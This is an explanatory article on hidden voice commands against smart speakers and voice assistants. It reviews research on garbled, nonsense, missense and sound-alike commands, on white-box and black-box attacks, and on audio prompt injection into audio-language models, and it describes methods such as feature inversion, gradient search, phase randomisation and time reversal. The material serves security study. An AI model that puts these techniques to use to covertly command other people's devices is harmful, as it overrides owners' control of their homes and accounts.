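# Hidden voice commands against smart speakers, and assistants that obey any voice

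## How a smart speaker turns sound into an action

A smart speaker is an internet-connected loudspeaker with built-in microphones and a voice assistant, which is software such as Alexa, Gemini for Home or Siri that carries out spoken requests. People use it to play music, set timers and control other equipment in the home. The Echo Dot that went on sale in October for $99.99 has a built-in hub for lights, locks and thermostats (Amazon, 2026). There are more than 600 million Alexa devices, according to *Next-Generation Personal Assistant*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

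Smart speakers can act on sounds that are not ordinary speech. Since the mid-2010s, security researchers have built hidden voice commands, which are sounds that a device treats as a command but that people nearby do not understand, notice or recognize as one. Following an ordinary request through the device makes it easier to see why these sounds work. Suppose someone in a bedroom says the wake word, the phrase that makes a waiting device start processing a request, and then says "turn off the bedside lamp".

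### From the microphone to the wake word

The microphone turns changes in air pressure into a varying voltage. A converter measures that voltage thousands of times a second and rounds each measurement to a number. The sampling theorem requires at least two measurements per cycle of the highest frequency worth keeping. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) puts human speech below 10 kilohertz. CMU Sphinx, an open-source speech recogniser (the part of the system that turns recorded sound into text), uses 16,000 measurements a second, which covers frequencies up to 8 kilohertz. A filter ahead of the converter removes frequencies too high for the chosen rate, which would otherwise appear in the recording as false lower ones.

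Software then removes silence and frequencies outside the range of the voice. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016), an early study of attacks on phones, describes this filtering as rudimentary, because a sound that is not speech still gets through if it is loud enough and in the right frequency range. Products in 2026 do more. The new Echo Dot has a chip that filters out background noise, and *Meet the new Google Home Speaker, built for Gemini* (Chen and Alexander, 2026) describes microphone processing that adapts to the surroundings. Amazon and Google present these features as ways to understand speech better, not as security measures.

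Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* that voice assistants stay dormant until the device detects the wake word, then send the speech that follows to the maker's service. Detection has to tolerate accents and mumbling, so it makes mistakes. Li and colleagues report that Siri started transcribing after people nearby said "Are you serious?" or "a series of". On Google's speaker, the Continued Conversation feature keeps the microphone open briefly after a reply, so the user can ask a follow-up question without repeating "Ok Google".

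### Acoustic features

Many recognisers do not work on the raw stream of measurements. They cut the recording into frames, slices of about 20 milliseconds, within which the sound hardly changes. They then reduce each frame to a few numbers, its acoustic features. In 2016 Carlini and colleagues could write that recognisers almost always used one kind, the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients. Sphinx computes them on frames of 26 milliseconds (410 measurements). A new frame begins every 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring frames overlap. The calculation runs as follows:

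1. Sphinx weakens the low frequencies and fades the frame in and out at its edges.
2. A Fourier transform splits the frame into 257 frequencies, and Sphinx keeps the energy at each.
3. Sphinx adds up these energies in 40 bands. The bands follow the mel scale, an approximation of human hearing, and are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones.
4. It takes the logarithm of each of the 40 totals.
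5. A second transform, the discrete cosine transform, describes the shape that the 40 values form, and Sphinx keeps the first 13 numbers of that description.

The full computation is MFCC(x) = C log(B‖Ax‖²), where x is the frame, the matrix A performs the first two steps up to the squaring, B adds up the bands and C performs the final transform. The squaring and the logarithm apply to each entry separately.

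At 100 frames a second and 13 coefficients a frame, each second of sound goes from 16,000 measurements to 1,300 numbers. Sphinx then subtracts a running average from each coefficient, which cancels steady influences such as the volume of the recording. It also adds 13 numbers that measure how fast the coefficients change and 13 more that measure how that rate changes, so each frame ends up with 39 numbers.

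These steps discard much of the information in the sound. Squaring the output of the Fourier transform removes phase, which is the point in its cycle at which each frequency starts. Adding up bands merges neighbouring frequencies. Keeping only 13 numbers preserves the broad outline of the spectrum, which holds most of the difference between one vowel and another, but drops the fine ripple that carries much of the pitch. Engineers want these losses because a word should register as the same word whether a child or an adult says it. But quite different waveforms can produce nearly the same 13 numbers, and a listener may hear one as speech and another as hiss. Garbled commands exploit this by sounding like noise or distorted speech to people while the device still recognises them as words.

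To recognize speech, Sphinx first uses the features to estimate how probable each frame would be under each phoneme. Phonemes are the basic speech sounds that make up words. A hidden Markov model, which describes which sounds may follow which, links probable phonemes into words from a dictionary, and the search keeps only the 100 most likely paths through the model. Many later systems use neural networks for this step. Finally, a language model ranks the candidate sentences by grammar and by which words tend to occur together. When Carlini and colleagues ran Sphinx without a language model, it transcribed "four" as "for", because the two words sound the same.

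### From words to the lamp

The recogniser has now produced the text "turn off the bedside lamp". A language-understanding component extracts the action and the object, and the assistant matches "bedside lamp" to a device on the household's account. It then sends the instruction to switch it off and gives the user feedback.

Unless the maker adds a separate check, none of these steps depends on who or what made the sound. If sound from a television has features that lead to the same text, the same lamp turns off.

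### Assistants built on audio-language models

The chain above passes text from one specialised component to the next. An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as direct input and can answer or use tools. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, contrast the two designs. The older cascade, with text in the middle, loses acoustic information and adds delay. The newer end-to-end design handles sound and text inside one model, and engineers have three ways of feeding the sound in:

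- They can convert it into discrete tokens, units that the model handles much as it handles pieces of words.
- They can keep continuous features and use an adapter to project them into the same numerical space as the model's text.
- They can combine the two, since tokens are compact and continuous features retain more acoustic detail.

These systems keep acoustic features because they no longer have to reduce everything to text. Amazon's Nova Sonic, a speech model for outside developers, is an example. Rohit Prasad, then Amazon's head scientist for artificial general intelligence, told VentureBeat in April 2025 that it merges three previously separate models for speech-to-text, text understanding and text-to-speech. Amazon trained it to preserve tone, prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) and speaking style (Amazon, 2025). Its successor, Nova 2 Sonic, can call outside tools in the background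 while it continues responding to new speech, according to AWS. This design still overlaps with the text-based one, because Nova Sonic also generates transcripts, which developers can use to trigger other software.

The change complicates security. Chen and colleagues point out that the audio in a voice chat may contain the user's instruction, material the user wants analysed, or both. A sentence inside a recording can therefore reach the model through the same channel as the owner's request.

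Which design do the three main assistants use in late 2026? Their makers have answered only in part.

Alexa+, the current generation of Alexa, has elements of the newer design. VentureBeat reported that Amazon had built two parts of Nova Sonic into it, the encoder that turns speech into a representation for the model and the synthesiser that produces the voice. Amazon says a routing system matches each request with a suitable model, using its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. It is unclear from these accounts whether the chosen model receives a representation of the sound or a transcript.

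Google is less specific about its speakers. Google's *Gemini for Home* announces that Gemini replaces Google Assistant on them, and Chen and Alexander describe what the new assistant can do but don't state whether sound goes straight into the model. We can't infer this from a speaker's use of Gemini, because Google has both native-audio and transcription models. Xu and Sainath, in *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions*, present a Gemini model with native audio for live voice agents. In August Android Authority (2026) reported that Google was adding a separate transcription model, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, to Gemini Live and other products.

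Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, works on the HomePod mini 2 after a software update, as Morgan (2026) reported on December 2 in *Apple’s HomePod mini 2 now has Siri AI*. The original HomePod mini will not get it, according to Christoffel (2026) in *Apple confirms Siri AI is not coming to the original HomePod mini*, so it still uses the older Siri. The Next Web's *Apple’s real AI story isn’t Siri* describes five underlying models, two on Apple's devices and three in the cloud, which Apple built with Google. One of the on-device models accepts speech and can produce it, as *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* explains. Apple therefore has an audio-language model, but a HomePod may not use it.

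### Terms for describing an attack

Claims about attacks on these systems depend heavily on the test conditions, including what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the recogniser's algorithms and the numerical values that training gave them. Anyone can get this information for Sphinx, because its code and models are public. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit sounds and see what comes out. Wang and colleagues place Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa and Samsung's Bixby in this category.

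An attacker can still learn from a black box by submitting a sound, reading the result, changing the sound a little and trying again. Wang and colleagues say that an accurate estimate of how to change the sound takes 1,000 or more queries, and services tend to restrict heavy querying by one user. Audio made against one recogniser can also succeed against a different one, which is called transfer. An attacker who can count on transfer can work on an open model and never query the target. The distinction between black-box and white-box attacks also weakens when a company publishes a model closely related to its commercial one, which Chen and colleagues use to justify their white-box assumption.

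How the sound reaches the recogniser matters as much. In an over-the-air attack, the attacker plays audio into a room and a microphone picks it up. Many experiments instead feed the recogniser an audio file. The file arrives unchanged, whereas sound in a room weakens as it travels, bounces off walls and furniture, and mixes with other sounds.

Researchers express that last difficulty as a signal-to-noise ratio, which states how much louder the wanted sound is than the background. The ratio is given in decibels and equals 10 log₁₀(signal power ÷ noise power). In one test, Carlini and colleagues measured commands at 88 decibels against background noise at 73, a ratio of 15 decibels, which means the command had about 32 times as much power as the noise. At 0 decibels the two are equally strong. Some papers also use this ratio to describe how faint an attacker's alteration is compared with the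 music or speech that carries it. The alteration then counts as the noise, so a higher ratio means the change is harder to hear.

### Who is speaking, and what that person may do

The recogniser determines what was said, but not who said it or whether that person is allowed to have it done. It can correctly transcribe "unlock the front door" even if the speaker is a guest who isn't allowed to unlock it.

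Identifying who spoke takes a different model from the one used for speech recognition. Li and colleagues explain that speech recognition reduces the differences between speakers as far as possible, while speaker recognition emphasises them. Both can start from the same acoustic features. Each member of the household first enrols by recording some speech, and the system uses the recording to build a model of their voice.

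Speaker identification decides which enrolled person is talking, usually to personalise the answer, for instance by opening the right calendar. The system compares the new speech with every enrolled voice and picks the closest. If its designers assumed that the talker is always enrolled, it will also match a stranger to one of the enrolled people. Speaker verification decides whether the talker is a particular enrolled person, and rejects anyone else. Wang and colleagues divide it into feature extraction, a background model, a model of the enrolled speaker, scoring and a decision. The background model represents voices in general, so that the score can reflect what is distinctive about the enrolled speaker's voice.

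The system computes a similarity score s and accepts the speaker if s is at least a threshold θ, which the designer chooses. Every value of θ produces some errors because the same person sounds different with a cold or from across the room, and some people sound alike. A false acceptance occurs when the system accepts someone other than the enrolled person, and a false rejection occurs when it refuses the enrolled person. Raising θ reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. For example, if a family makes 40 requests a day, a false rejection rate of 5 percent would mean two wrongful refusals daily, which may be tolerable for a door lock but much less so for a lamp.

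Correctly matching a voice to a user does not determine what that user is allowed to do. A system that correctly recognises a six-year-old still needs a rule on whether six-year-olds may order groceries. A matching voice also does not prove that a living person is speaking, since a loudspeaker can play a recording or a synthetic imitation. Distinguishing a live speaker from a loudspeaker is a separate task called liveness detection.

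By default, smart speakers act on requests from any voice in range. The microphone picks up people in the room, but also the television, a video on a visitor's phone and a voice through an open window, whereas a touchscreen responds only to someone who can reach it. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) notes that voice interfaces often carry out commands from any nearby device that can play audio. Carlini and colleagues made a broader point in 2016: "Voice is a broadcast channel", open to anyone who can make a sound near the device.

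## What counts as a hidden voice command

Carlini and colleagues define a hidden voice command as the solution to a search problem. Let f be the speech recogniser, y the text of the attacker's command, and A the set of sounds that a person would not recognise as speech. The attacker has to find a sound x in A for which f(x) = y. The recogniser has to output that particular text, so causing some other transcription error is not enough.

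The machine's side of this definition is easy to check, since anyone can play the sound and read the transcript, but the human side is harder. Elsewhere in the same paper, Carlini and colleagues describe hidden commands more loosely, as ones that a device executes but that its user doesn't understand and perhaps doesn't notice. Some of their own examples fit only this looser description. A journalist who tried the commands made for Google's recogniser reported in Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* that most of them sounded like a demon speaking. People would still recognise that as speech of a kind, so a strict reading of A would exclude those commands.

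### Not understood, not noticed, not heard

"Hidden" can mean three things. People may hear a sound without understanding the words, they may not notice that it is a command, or they may hear nothing. A command that nobody hears is also neither understood nor noticed, but either of the first two properties can occur without the other. For example, an unintelligible growl from the television may still make people suspicious, and people may understand a clear sentence without realizing it is a command.

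Researchers sometimes assume that if people can't understand a command, they also won't recognize it as an attack. In the attack scenario in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, a victim close to the loudspeaker may hear the sound but can't decipher it, and so would not know that an attack is under way. That conclusion depends on the scenario's further assumption that the victim is not listening for an attack.

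In *Attack and Defence Modelling for Attacks via the Speech Interface*, Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith classify attacks by what people perceive. Overt attacks use plain speech. Covert attacks disguise the command as silence, noise, music, nonsense, or "missense", speech that seems to be about something else. The table below applies the three properties to these attacks and to sound-alike wake words. It lists each attack's intended effect, which experiments do not always confirm.

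| Type of sound | Do people hear it? | Do they understand the command? | Do they notice a command? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaudible command: ultrasound, vibration or light that becomes speech only inside the microphone | No | No | No |
| Garbled command: noise or distorted speech | Yes | No | Perhaps, if the noise seems odd |
| Adversarial audio: ordinary sound with a computed change that makes a recogniser produce the attacker's text or action | Yes, as music, speech or another ordinary sound | No | No |
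| Nonsense words | Yes, as strange speech | No | Perhaps |
| Missense: a sentence whose meaning the assistant gets wrong | Yes | They understand a different meaning | No |
| Sound-alike wake word | Yes | Perhaps, if it is close to the real one | Perhaps |
| Plain spoken command | Yes, if anyone is there | Yes, if they know the language | Yes, if they are paying attention |

### Nonsense words and misread sentences

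Made-up words are a hard case for the definition because people hear them as speech. In *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant*, Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith (2018) first checked how the assistant handles such words. They said "voo terg spron" to it three times, and it transcribed "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom". A person can decide that such words mean nothing, but the assistant either reported that it had not understood or matched them to real words.

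The researchers then looked for made-up words that the assistant would mistake for a command. A script changed the opening consonants of words in five short commands to make rhyming words, and discarded any that were real English words. For example, "What's my name" became "smots kai spaim". The recogniser's language model may help this kind of attack, because once the assistant has taken the first made-up word for "turn", the model assigns a higher probability to the other words of a familiar command.

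Bispham and colleagues ran around 2,000 tests with audio files and found three working phrases for each command, along with 15 substitutes for "Hey Google". They combined every substitute with every working phrase and played the resulting 225 recordings from a phone to a microphone connected to a computer running Google Assistant. Four recordings worked. One turned a light on and three turned it red, but they did not work reliably when the researchers played them again.

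Native English speakers then listened to twelve of the successful recordings and wrote down any meaning they heard. Of the 17 people who gave valid answers, eight found no meaning in any recording. Others heard unrelated phrases such as "hands off the yacht", but three people heard "turn on light" in one recording. Bispham and colleagues write in their discussion that no listener heard a command to the assistant, which is true only if a command has to include the wake word.

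The strict definition excludes these phrases, since a listener who writes "hurn glights grew" has heard the sound as speech. But most listeners didn't understand them, so they are hidden in the first sense. The experiment also shows a problem with the machine's side of the definition, because several different texts may trigger the action an attacker wants. One recording meant to produce "turn on light" came out as "switch on the light", and the light still turned on.

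In a missense attack, the recogniser may transcribe every word correctly, and the language-understanding component makes the mistake instead. Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith, in *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant and Missense Attacks on Amazon Alexa*, built a dummy banking application for Alexa and tested it in Amazon's developer environment. The question "How much ice-cream do I have" triggered the function that reports an account balance, and so did a question about a "currant" balance. To cover such cases, f has to stand for the whole assistant and y for an action.

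Bispham and colleagues argue that people would not notice such commands, because listeners settle on the meaning that fits the context without considering others. For example, someone who hears that a man nailed a board across a window does not think of a board of directors. This is plausible for a sentence spoken during a relevant conversation, but a question about ice cream addressed to Alexa would still sound like a request to Alexa.

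### Sound-alike wake words

*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020) uses the term "accidental trigger" for an unrelated word or sound that a smart speaker mistakes for its wake word. A well-known example is "cocaine noodles" being heard as "OK Google", which *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (2022) cites from earlier work. Researchers in Germany played hours of television dialogue and news to smart speakers and found more than 1,000 accidental triggers, according to *More than 1,000 Phrases Will Accidentally Awaken Alexa, Siri, and Google Assistant* (2020).

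Some triggers differ greatly from the real wake word when both are written as pronunciation codes. *LeakyPick* (2020) tested English and random words on an Echo Dot and found 89 that reliably woke it. The study converted each word into a code for its pronunciation and counted the single-letter changes needed to turn that code into the one for "Alexa". For 52 of the 89 words, it took three or more changes, and the code for "Alexa" has only four letters. This count compares codes, though, and listeners may judge the similarity differently.

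Researchers differ on how such words sound to people. *FakeWake* (2021) describes a program that generated 965 sound-alike words for eight smart speakers, and calls them "innocent-sounding". Wang and colleagues also searched for sound-alikes by computer and had a standard male voice speak them. The three best for each system woke a Google Home every time, the Echo and Siri in 80 to 100 percent of attempts, and Samsung's Bixby in 70 to 80 percent. But Wang and colleagues caution that people might also mistake these words for the real wake words. "Hey sirr e", for instance, differs from "Hey Siri" mainly in its pauses.

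A sound-alike that people also hear as the wake word is hardly hidden. "Cocaine noodles" comes closer to being hidden, because a listener can understand both words without realising that the phrase has activated anything. In either case, the attacker still needs to follow the wake word with a command. Manufacturers have also added a second check of the wake word in the cloud, as *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* explains. False wake-ups remain a research problem, and *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) proposes a way to suppress them after the recogniser has processed the speech.

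Most accidental triggers are not attacks, because nobody chose a command and searched for a sound to produce it. An attacker can still use these sounds, since they already trigger the assistant.

### Unfamiliar languages and empty rooms

Suppose a speaker set to German picks up "Mach das Licht aus" while the only person in the room is a visitor who knows no German. The visitor recognises speech but doesn't understand it, and might guess that someone is addressing the device. The owner would understand the command. The set A therefore depends on who is listening, so a claim that a command is hidden should specify the listeners. The nonsense-word study used native English speakers, and Carlini and colleagues recruited only US citizens.

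A plain command played to an empty room is an overt attack rather than a hidden one, even though nobody hears it. The definition depends on what a person *would* recognise, and the sound has none of the three properties because anyone who came in would understand it. Bispham and colleagues say that overt attacks rely on the user being distracted or away.

Someone who hears a plain command can intervene, though perhaps only after the device has begun to act. Unplugging the speaker before leaving home keeps it from obeying commands while the house is empty. Neither defense works against a hidden command played while the owner is at home, even if the owner is attentive.

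### Measuring what people understand

The most direct test of whether people understand a sound is to have them write down what they hear. Carlini and colleagues did this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online service for small paid tasks. They told workers that software might have altered the speech in the recordings, asked for a best guess, and paid a bonus for each correct answer. Workers could replay a recording as often as they liked, but none heard both the normal and garbled versions of the same command.

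Four of the researchers then judged whether each transcript had the same meaning as the command, without knowing which version the worker had heard. They counted "activate airplane functionality" as understanding "turn on airplane mode". Each pair of judges agreed on more than 95 percent of the transcripts. The workers had an easier task than a person at home, who may hear the sound only once and has no reason to expect words in it.

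Carlini and colleagues also measured understanding by phoneme edit distance, which doesn't require anyone to judge meaning. The distance, δ, is the smallest number of phoneme insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the listener's transcript into the command. They divided it by L, the number of phonemes in the command, to get φ = δ/L, and counted a value below 0.5 as understanding. "Call nine one one" has 12 phonemes. A listener who writes "call nine one" has missed three of them, so φ = 3/12 = 0.25 and the transcript passes, although the phone number is wrong.

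A second version of the score, δ/(δ + L), is 0 for a perfect transcript and approaches 1 as δ grows. A listener who writes nothing scores 0.5, because all L phonemes are missing. A transcript that scores above 0.5 is further from the command than a blank page.

Carlini and colleagues say that the two methods largely agree, but their results can differ widely. The judges found that 24 percent of transcripts of the garbled "turn on airplane mode" had the right meaning. The phoneme rule, applied to a smaller set of transcripts, counted 47 percent as understood. For garbled commands made with full knowledge of the recogniser, the judges accepted one transcript out of 377 and the phoneme rule accepted 37. A listener who gets half the sounds right often still can't work out what a command would do.

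Software can also estimate intelligibility without listeners. The Short-Time Objective Intelligibility measure, or STOI, compares an altered recording with the clean original. It splits both into frequency bands and short overlapping segments, measures how closely their rises and falls in loudness match, and averages the results. Scores normally lie between 0 and 1. A higher score predicts better understanding, but it is not the fraction of words a person would get right.

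Wang and colleagues used STOI to score garbled commands that they had recreated from earlier studies. Commands made with Carlini and colleagues' method averaged 0.57, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that people might make out the words. Another method, which scrambles the phase of the sound, lowered the score to 0.06, but none of the recognisers they tested understood the result either. They give no score for sped-up commands, presumably because STOI needs two recordings that line up in time.

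All of these methods measure whether people understand a command. Carlini and colleagues tested whether people recognize a garbled command as speech. They placed one between two normal spoken phrases and asked workers to transcribe the recording. Only 24 percent tried to transcribe the middle part. This comes closer to testing whether people notice a command, but the workers were concentrating on the recording, and someone cooking dinner with the television on might notice less.

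### Priming

Listeners who already know the words in a distorted recording tend to hear them. This effect, which psychologists call priming, can make a hidden command seem much easier to understand than it would be for an unsuspecting person. Hadi Abdullah and colleagues keep the text of their samples off the website for *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* because visitors who knew the words would understand the audio immediately.

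Corcoran, Perera and colleagues (2022), in *Expectations boost the reconstruction of auditory features from electrophysiological responses*, measured the effect. Nineteen people heard a degraded sentence and rated its clarity from 1 to 4. They then saw the correct text, a different sentence or a row of hash symbols, and heard and rated the same recording again. Only the correct text reliably made the speech clearer. After people saw the correct text, the researchers could also reconstruct the loudness pattern of the speech more accurately from their brain activity, which suggests that the text changed how people processed the sound and not just how they rated it.

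In *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech*, Sohoglu, Peelle and colleagues (2013) found that text made speech seem clearest when it appeared before the speech, and that the effect declined when the text appeared more than 120 milliseconds after the speech began. A video that shows the command on screen before playing the attack therefore gives viewers a poor idea of what a victim would hear, since the victim's first clue may be a lamp turning off after the sound has finished.

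Priming also affects the people who make hidden commands. They know the text, so they can't easily judge how the result sounds to others. Carlini and colleagues believed their garbled version of "call 911" was unintelligible, but Mechanical Turk workers transcribed it correctly 94 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the normal version.

Carlini and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of managing priming when choosing a recording. But knowing the words should have made the recording clearer to them, so their own priming doesn't explain why they found it unintelligible. They also suggested that "call 911" is such a common phrase in the United States that the workers may have been ready to hear it, which is a better explanation. They concluded that they should have tested candidate recordings on several rounds of online listeners, which any attacker could also do.

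## Garbled speech that machines still recognise

In 2015, Siri and Android's assistant, Google Now, obeyed anyone who spoke to them. Owners' one informal safeguard was that they would usually hear a stranger's command and could cancel it. That year, Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues asked in *Cocaine Noodles* whether an attacker could get around this with sounds that phones recognise as commands and people don't. In their main example, the "man-in-the-elevator" attack, an odd noise from an elevator's loudspeaker makes a passenger's phone text a number that charges for each message. The same noise in a radio programme or a popular video could reach millions of devices.

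The title refers to a phrase that Google Now often misrecognised as "OK Google", but the researchers recorded ordinary commands rather than searching for sound-alike words. They then distorted the recordings in a way that reduces people's understanding more than a machine's accuracy.

### Rebuilding a command from its acoustic features

A recogniser that works on acoustic features discards the rest of the sound. Vaidya and colleagues reduced a recorded command to its features, then reversed the calculation to turn them back into sound. The features don't contain enough information to restore the original, so the software fills the gaps with noise.

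Suppose one of the recogniser's bands covers four neighbouring frequencies, with energies of 9, 1, 1 and 1. The recogniser keeps only the total, 12. That total doesn't show which frequency was strongest, so a sound rebuilt from it might have an energy of 3 at each frequency. The recogniser still gets 12 from the rebuilt sound, but a listener hears something closer to hiss where the original had a clear tone.

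People can understand speech with a good deal of this damage. Hearing researchers use a similar distortion, noise-vocoded speech, to imitate what people hear through a cochlear implant. It keeps the rise and fall of loudness in each frequency band and replaces the detail inside the band with an artificial signal. According to *Effect of spectral degradation on speech intelligibility and cortical representation*, studies consistently find that listeners report more words correctly as the number of bands increases. An attacker therefore wants to keep as little detail as possible, but the recogniser needs some of it too. The attack works only if the machine can still recognise speech that is too damaged for people to understand.

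Vaidya and colleagues looked for that level by trial and error. They did not know how Google's recogniser calculated its features, but assumed it used mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, as most recognisers then did. They adjusted four settings that control how much detail the features keep, and submitted the results to Google's online speech service to see which it still transcribed. An attacker can do all this in advance, so the victim hears only the finished sound.

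Two of the researchers then listened to about 500 candidates each and chose 105 for Mechanical Turk workers to transcribe. From these they selected commands for a final test, favouring the ones that people found hardest to transcribe. The commands activated the assistant, called a number, sent a text message or opened a website. All of them worked on a Samsung phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeakers in a fairly quiet room. The test shows that the attack was possible, but it does not measure how often it works, because the researchers had already tuned their method against Google's recogniser and picked the best results.

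More than 95 percent of workers transcribed the plain "OK Google" perfectly. The median transcript of the garbled version needed as many phoneme corrections as the phrase has phonemes, which by this measure is no better than a blank answer. Guesses included "cookie coo coo", "I can't go back" and "Seek approval", although one worker came close with "Open Google".

Longer commands were easier to understand, which Vaidya and colleagues attributed to their length and to clues from context. More workers could identify the command to open Facebook than the one to open xkcd, a much less popular website. Listeners seem to fill in garbled speech with names they already know, so a command that names a famous website is harder to hide.

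### Two phones in a conference room

The four *Cocaine Noodles* researchers then joined a group at Berkeley for the 2016 study of hidden commands. Carlini and colleagues used the same program but made the test harder. They put the loudspeakers about three metres from a Samsung phone and an iPhone, both using Google's recogniser, in a conference room of 12 by 6 metres. Ceiling speakers played recordings of a casino, a classroom, a shopping mall and an audience applauding to add realistic background noise.

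The researchers played each version of each command to the phones 40 times at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels. The table shows how often the phones recognised each command and how often the researchers judged that Mechanical Turk workers had understood it.

| Command | Phones, plain version | Phones, garbled version | People, plain version | People, garbled version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
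| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| All three commands | 85% | 60% | 81% | 41% |

The bottom row includes "call 911", which people understood better when it was garbled. For the other two commands, the phones recognised 70 percent of the garbled versions and people understood 24 percent, so the average of 41 percent makes those two look easier to understand than they were.

Garbling "OK Google" made it much harder for people to understand but did not measurably reduce the phones' recognition of it. Their accuracy rose from 90 to 95 percent, but that is only two more successes in 40 trials and could easily be chance. The phones probably scored so high because makers train assistants to be especially sensitive to their own wake words, as Hadi Abdullah and colleagues point out in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*. Ordinary commands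 don't get this training, and garbling "turn on airplane mode" lowered the phones' accuracy by 30 percentage points.

An attacker usually needs both a wake word and a command. Suppose the attacker plays garbled versions of "OK Google" and "turn on airplane mode" one after the other, and suppose that success with one phrase doesn't affect the chance of success with the other:

- The phone recognises both with a probability of 0.95 × 0.45, or about 43 percent.
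- A listener misses both with a probability of 0.78 × 0.76, or about 59 percent.
- The phone recognises both while the listener misses both with a probability of 0.43 × 0.59, or about 25 percent.

About a quarter of the time, therefore, the attack would work without the listener understanding it. The same calculation for the plain versions gives about 2 percent, because people nearly always understand at least one of the two phrases. Garbling makes the whole attack less reliable, but when an attack succeeds, the listener is much more likely not to have understood it.

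The independence assumption is doubtful, since a burst of applause could spoil both phrases and a listener who catches "OK Google" may guess that a command comes next. But it doesn't matter very much, because the answer still lies between 22 and 34 percent if the results for the two phrases are linked as strongly as the percentages allow, in either direction. These figures assume that the phone's success is unrelated to the listener's, but in a real room, playing the sound more loudly or from closer might help both.

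The calculation also leaves out whether people notice the sound. Someone who doesn't understand a burst of distorted speech may still look at the phone and see what it is doing.

The phones failed to identify speech at all when the loudspeaker was more than 3.5 metres away or the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 5 decibels. With little background noise, the phones often transcribed at least 80 percent of the garbled commands correctly.

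### Searching for a sound with full knowledge of the recogniser

Carlini and colleagues also tried a white-box attack on the open-source recogniser CMU Sphinx. An attacker who knows exactly how the recogniser calculates features can search for a sound that produces the desired ones, rather than damaging a recording and hoping that the features survive.

The search needs a measure of how close a candidate sound has come. Carlini and colleagues began with this one:

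f(x) = Σⱼ zⱼ (MFCC(x)ⱼ − yⱼ)²

Here x is one frame of sound, MFCC(x) is the list of 13 features that Sphinx calculates from it, and y is the list that the attacker wants. The weight zⱼ sets how much feature j matters. If the features match exactly, f(x) is 0. The search uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to x in the direction that reduces f(x) fastest. It works through the command one frame at a time. Neighbouring frames overlap, so most of each new frame is already fixed and the search can change only the rest.

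This search did no better than the black-box attack. Carlini and colleagues improved it in two ways:

- They stopped aiming for one particular list of features. Sphinx accepts many different lists as the same phoneme, so the search could choose any that Sphinx would rate as probable. This gave it more freedom to move away from natural speech.
- They made each phoneme as short as Sphinx would tolerate. A phoneme in normal speech may last a dozen frames, and people rely on this timing. The hidden Markov model in Sphinx is much less sensitive to it, because it lets a sound continue for few or many frames.

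After the researchers adjusted the length of the phonemes, Sphinx recognised more than 90 percent of the phrases when they fed it the resulting files directly. But it could not transcribe the same files when they were played through a loudspeaker. Gradient descent tended to produce sudden spikes in the waveform, and a loudspeaker's membrane cannot move fast enough to reproduce them. The researchers penalised such spikes and built a mathematical model of how the loudspeaker and microphone changed the features, but neither step was enough.

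The solution was to include real playback in the search. A computer played each candidate, recorded it, compared the recorded features with the desired ones, and shifted its target to compensate for the difference. This made the attack so slow to prepare that producing "okay google, take a picture", about one second of sound, took 32 hours.

Carlini and colleagues then played that recording 100 times, half a metre from a microphone, and Sphinx recognised it 82 times. The judges accepted only one of the 377 transcripts that people wrote of the white-box commands, compared with 230 of 310 for a phrase spoken normally. Three-quarters of the white-box transcripts shared no words with the command.

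This was the strongest evidence of its time that a machine could recognise speech in a sound that people could not understand at all. But the test used only a large room, almost free of echoes and background noise, and a command that the search had adapted to one loudspeaker. The 82 percent comes from playing a single file repeatedly, so it does not show how often the method would succeed with other commands. Sphinx also only transcribed the sound, and no assistant had to wake up or take a picture.

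In slides on the study, Carlini and colleagues described a trade-off. Their white-box commands were heavily garbled but did not work with background noise. The black-box commands worked despite noise and echoes, and against a real product, but were "somewhat possible to recognize".

### Different sounds with nearly the same features

Abdullah's team argued in 2019 that an attacker could produce commands that are harder for people to understand without knowing how the recogniser works, because recognisers of many designs discard the same information. An attacker who changes only that information doesn't need to know what happens in the rest of the system.

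Phase is the clearest example of information that a recogniser can discard. For each frequency in a frame, the Fourier transform produces two numbers, a and b. The strength of that frequency is √(a² + b²), and its phase depends on the balance between the two. The strength is 5 if a is 3 and b is 4, but also if a is 5 and b is 0. A recogniser that keeps only the strength gets the same input in both cases, although the waveforms differ.

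Abdullah's team used four kinds of change, alone or in combination:

- Reversing short stretches of the recording. Playing a stretch backwards leaves the strength of each frequency in it unchanged. It also creates abrupt joins between one stretch and the next, which people hear as noise.
- Randomising the phase. This too leaves the strengths alone while making the waveform irregular.
- Adding high-pitched tones. Many recognisers filter out frequencies above the range of speech, but people hear the tones, which can distract from the words or even hurt.
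- Speeding up the speech. Recognisers have to cope with fast talkers, and some can follow speech at a rate that people find difficult.

Reversal worked best. Randomising the phase was less reliable because the attacker has to carry out a Fourier transform without knowing the details of the one in the target. The attacker also needs some trial and error, since too much distortion defeats any recogniser. Even so, the program could make a candidate in a fraction of a second, and attacks on the commercial services took fewer than ten queries to succeed. The team called its attacks practical partly because they were much faster than the 32-hour search against Sphinx.

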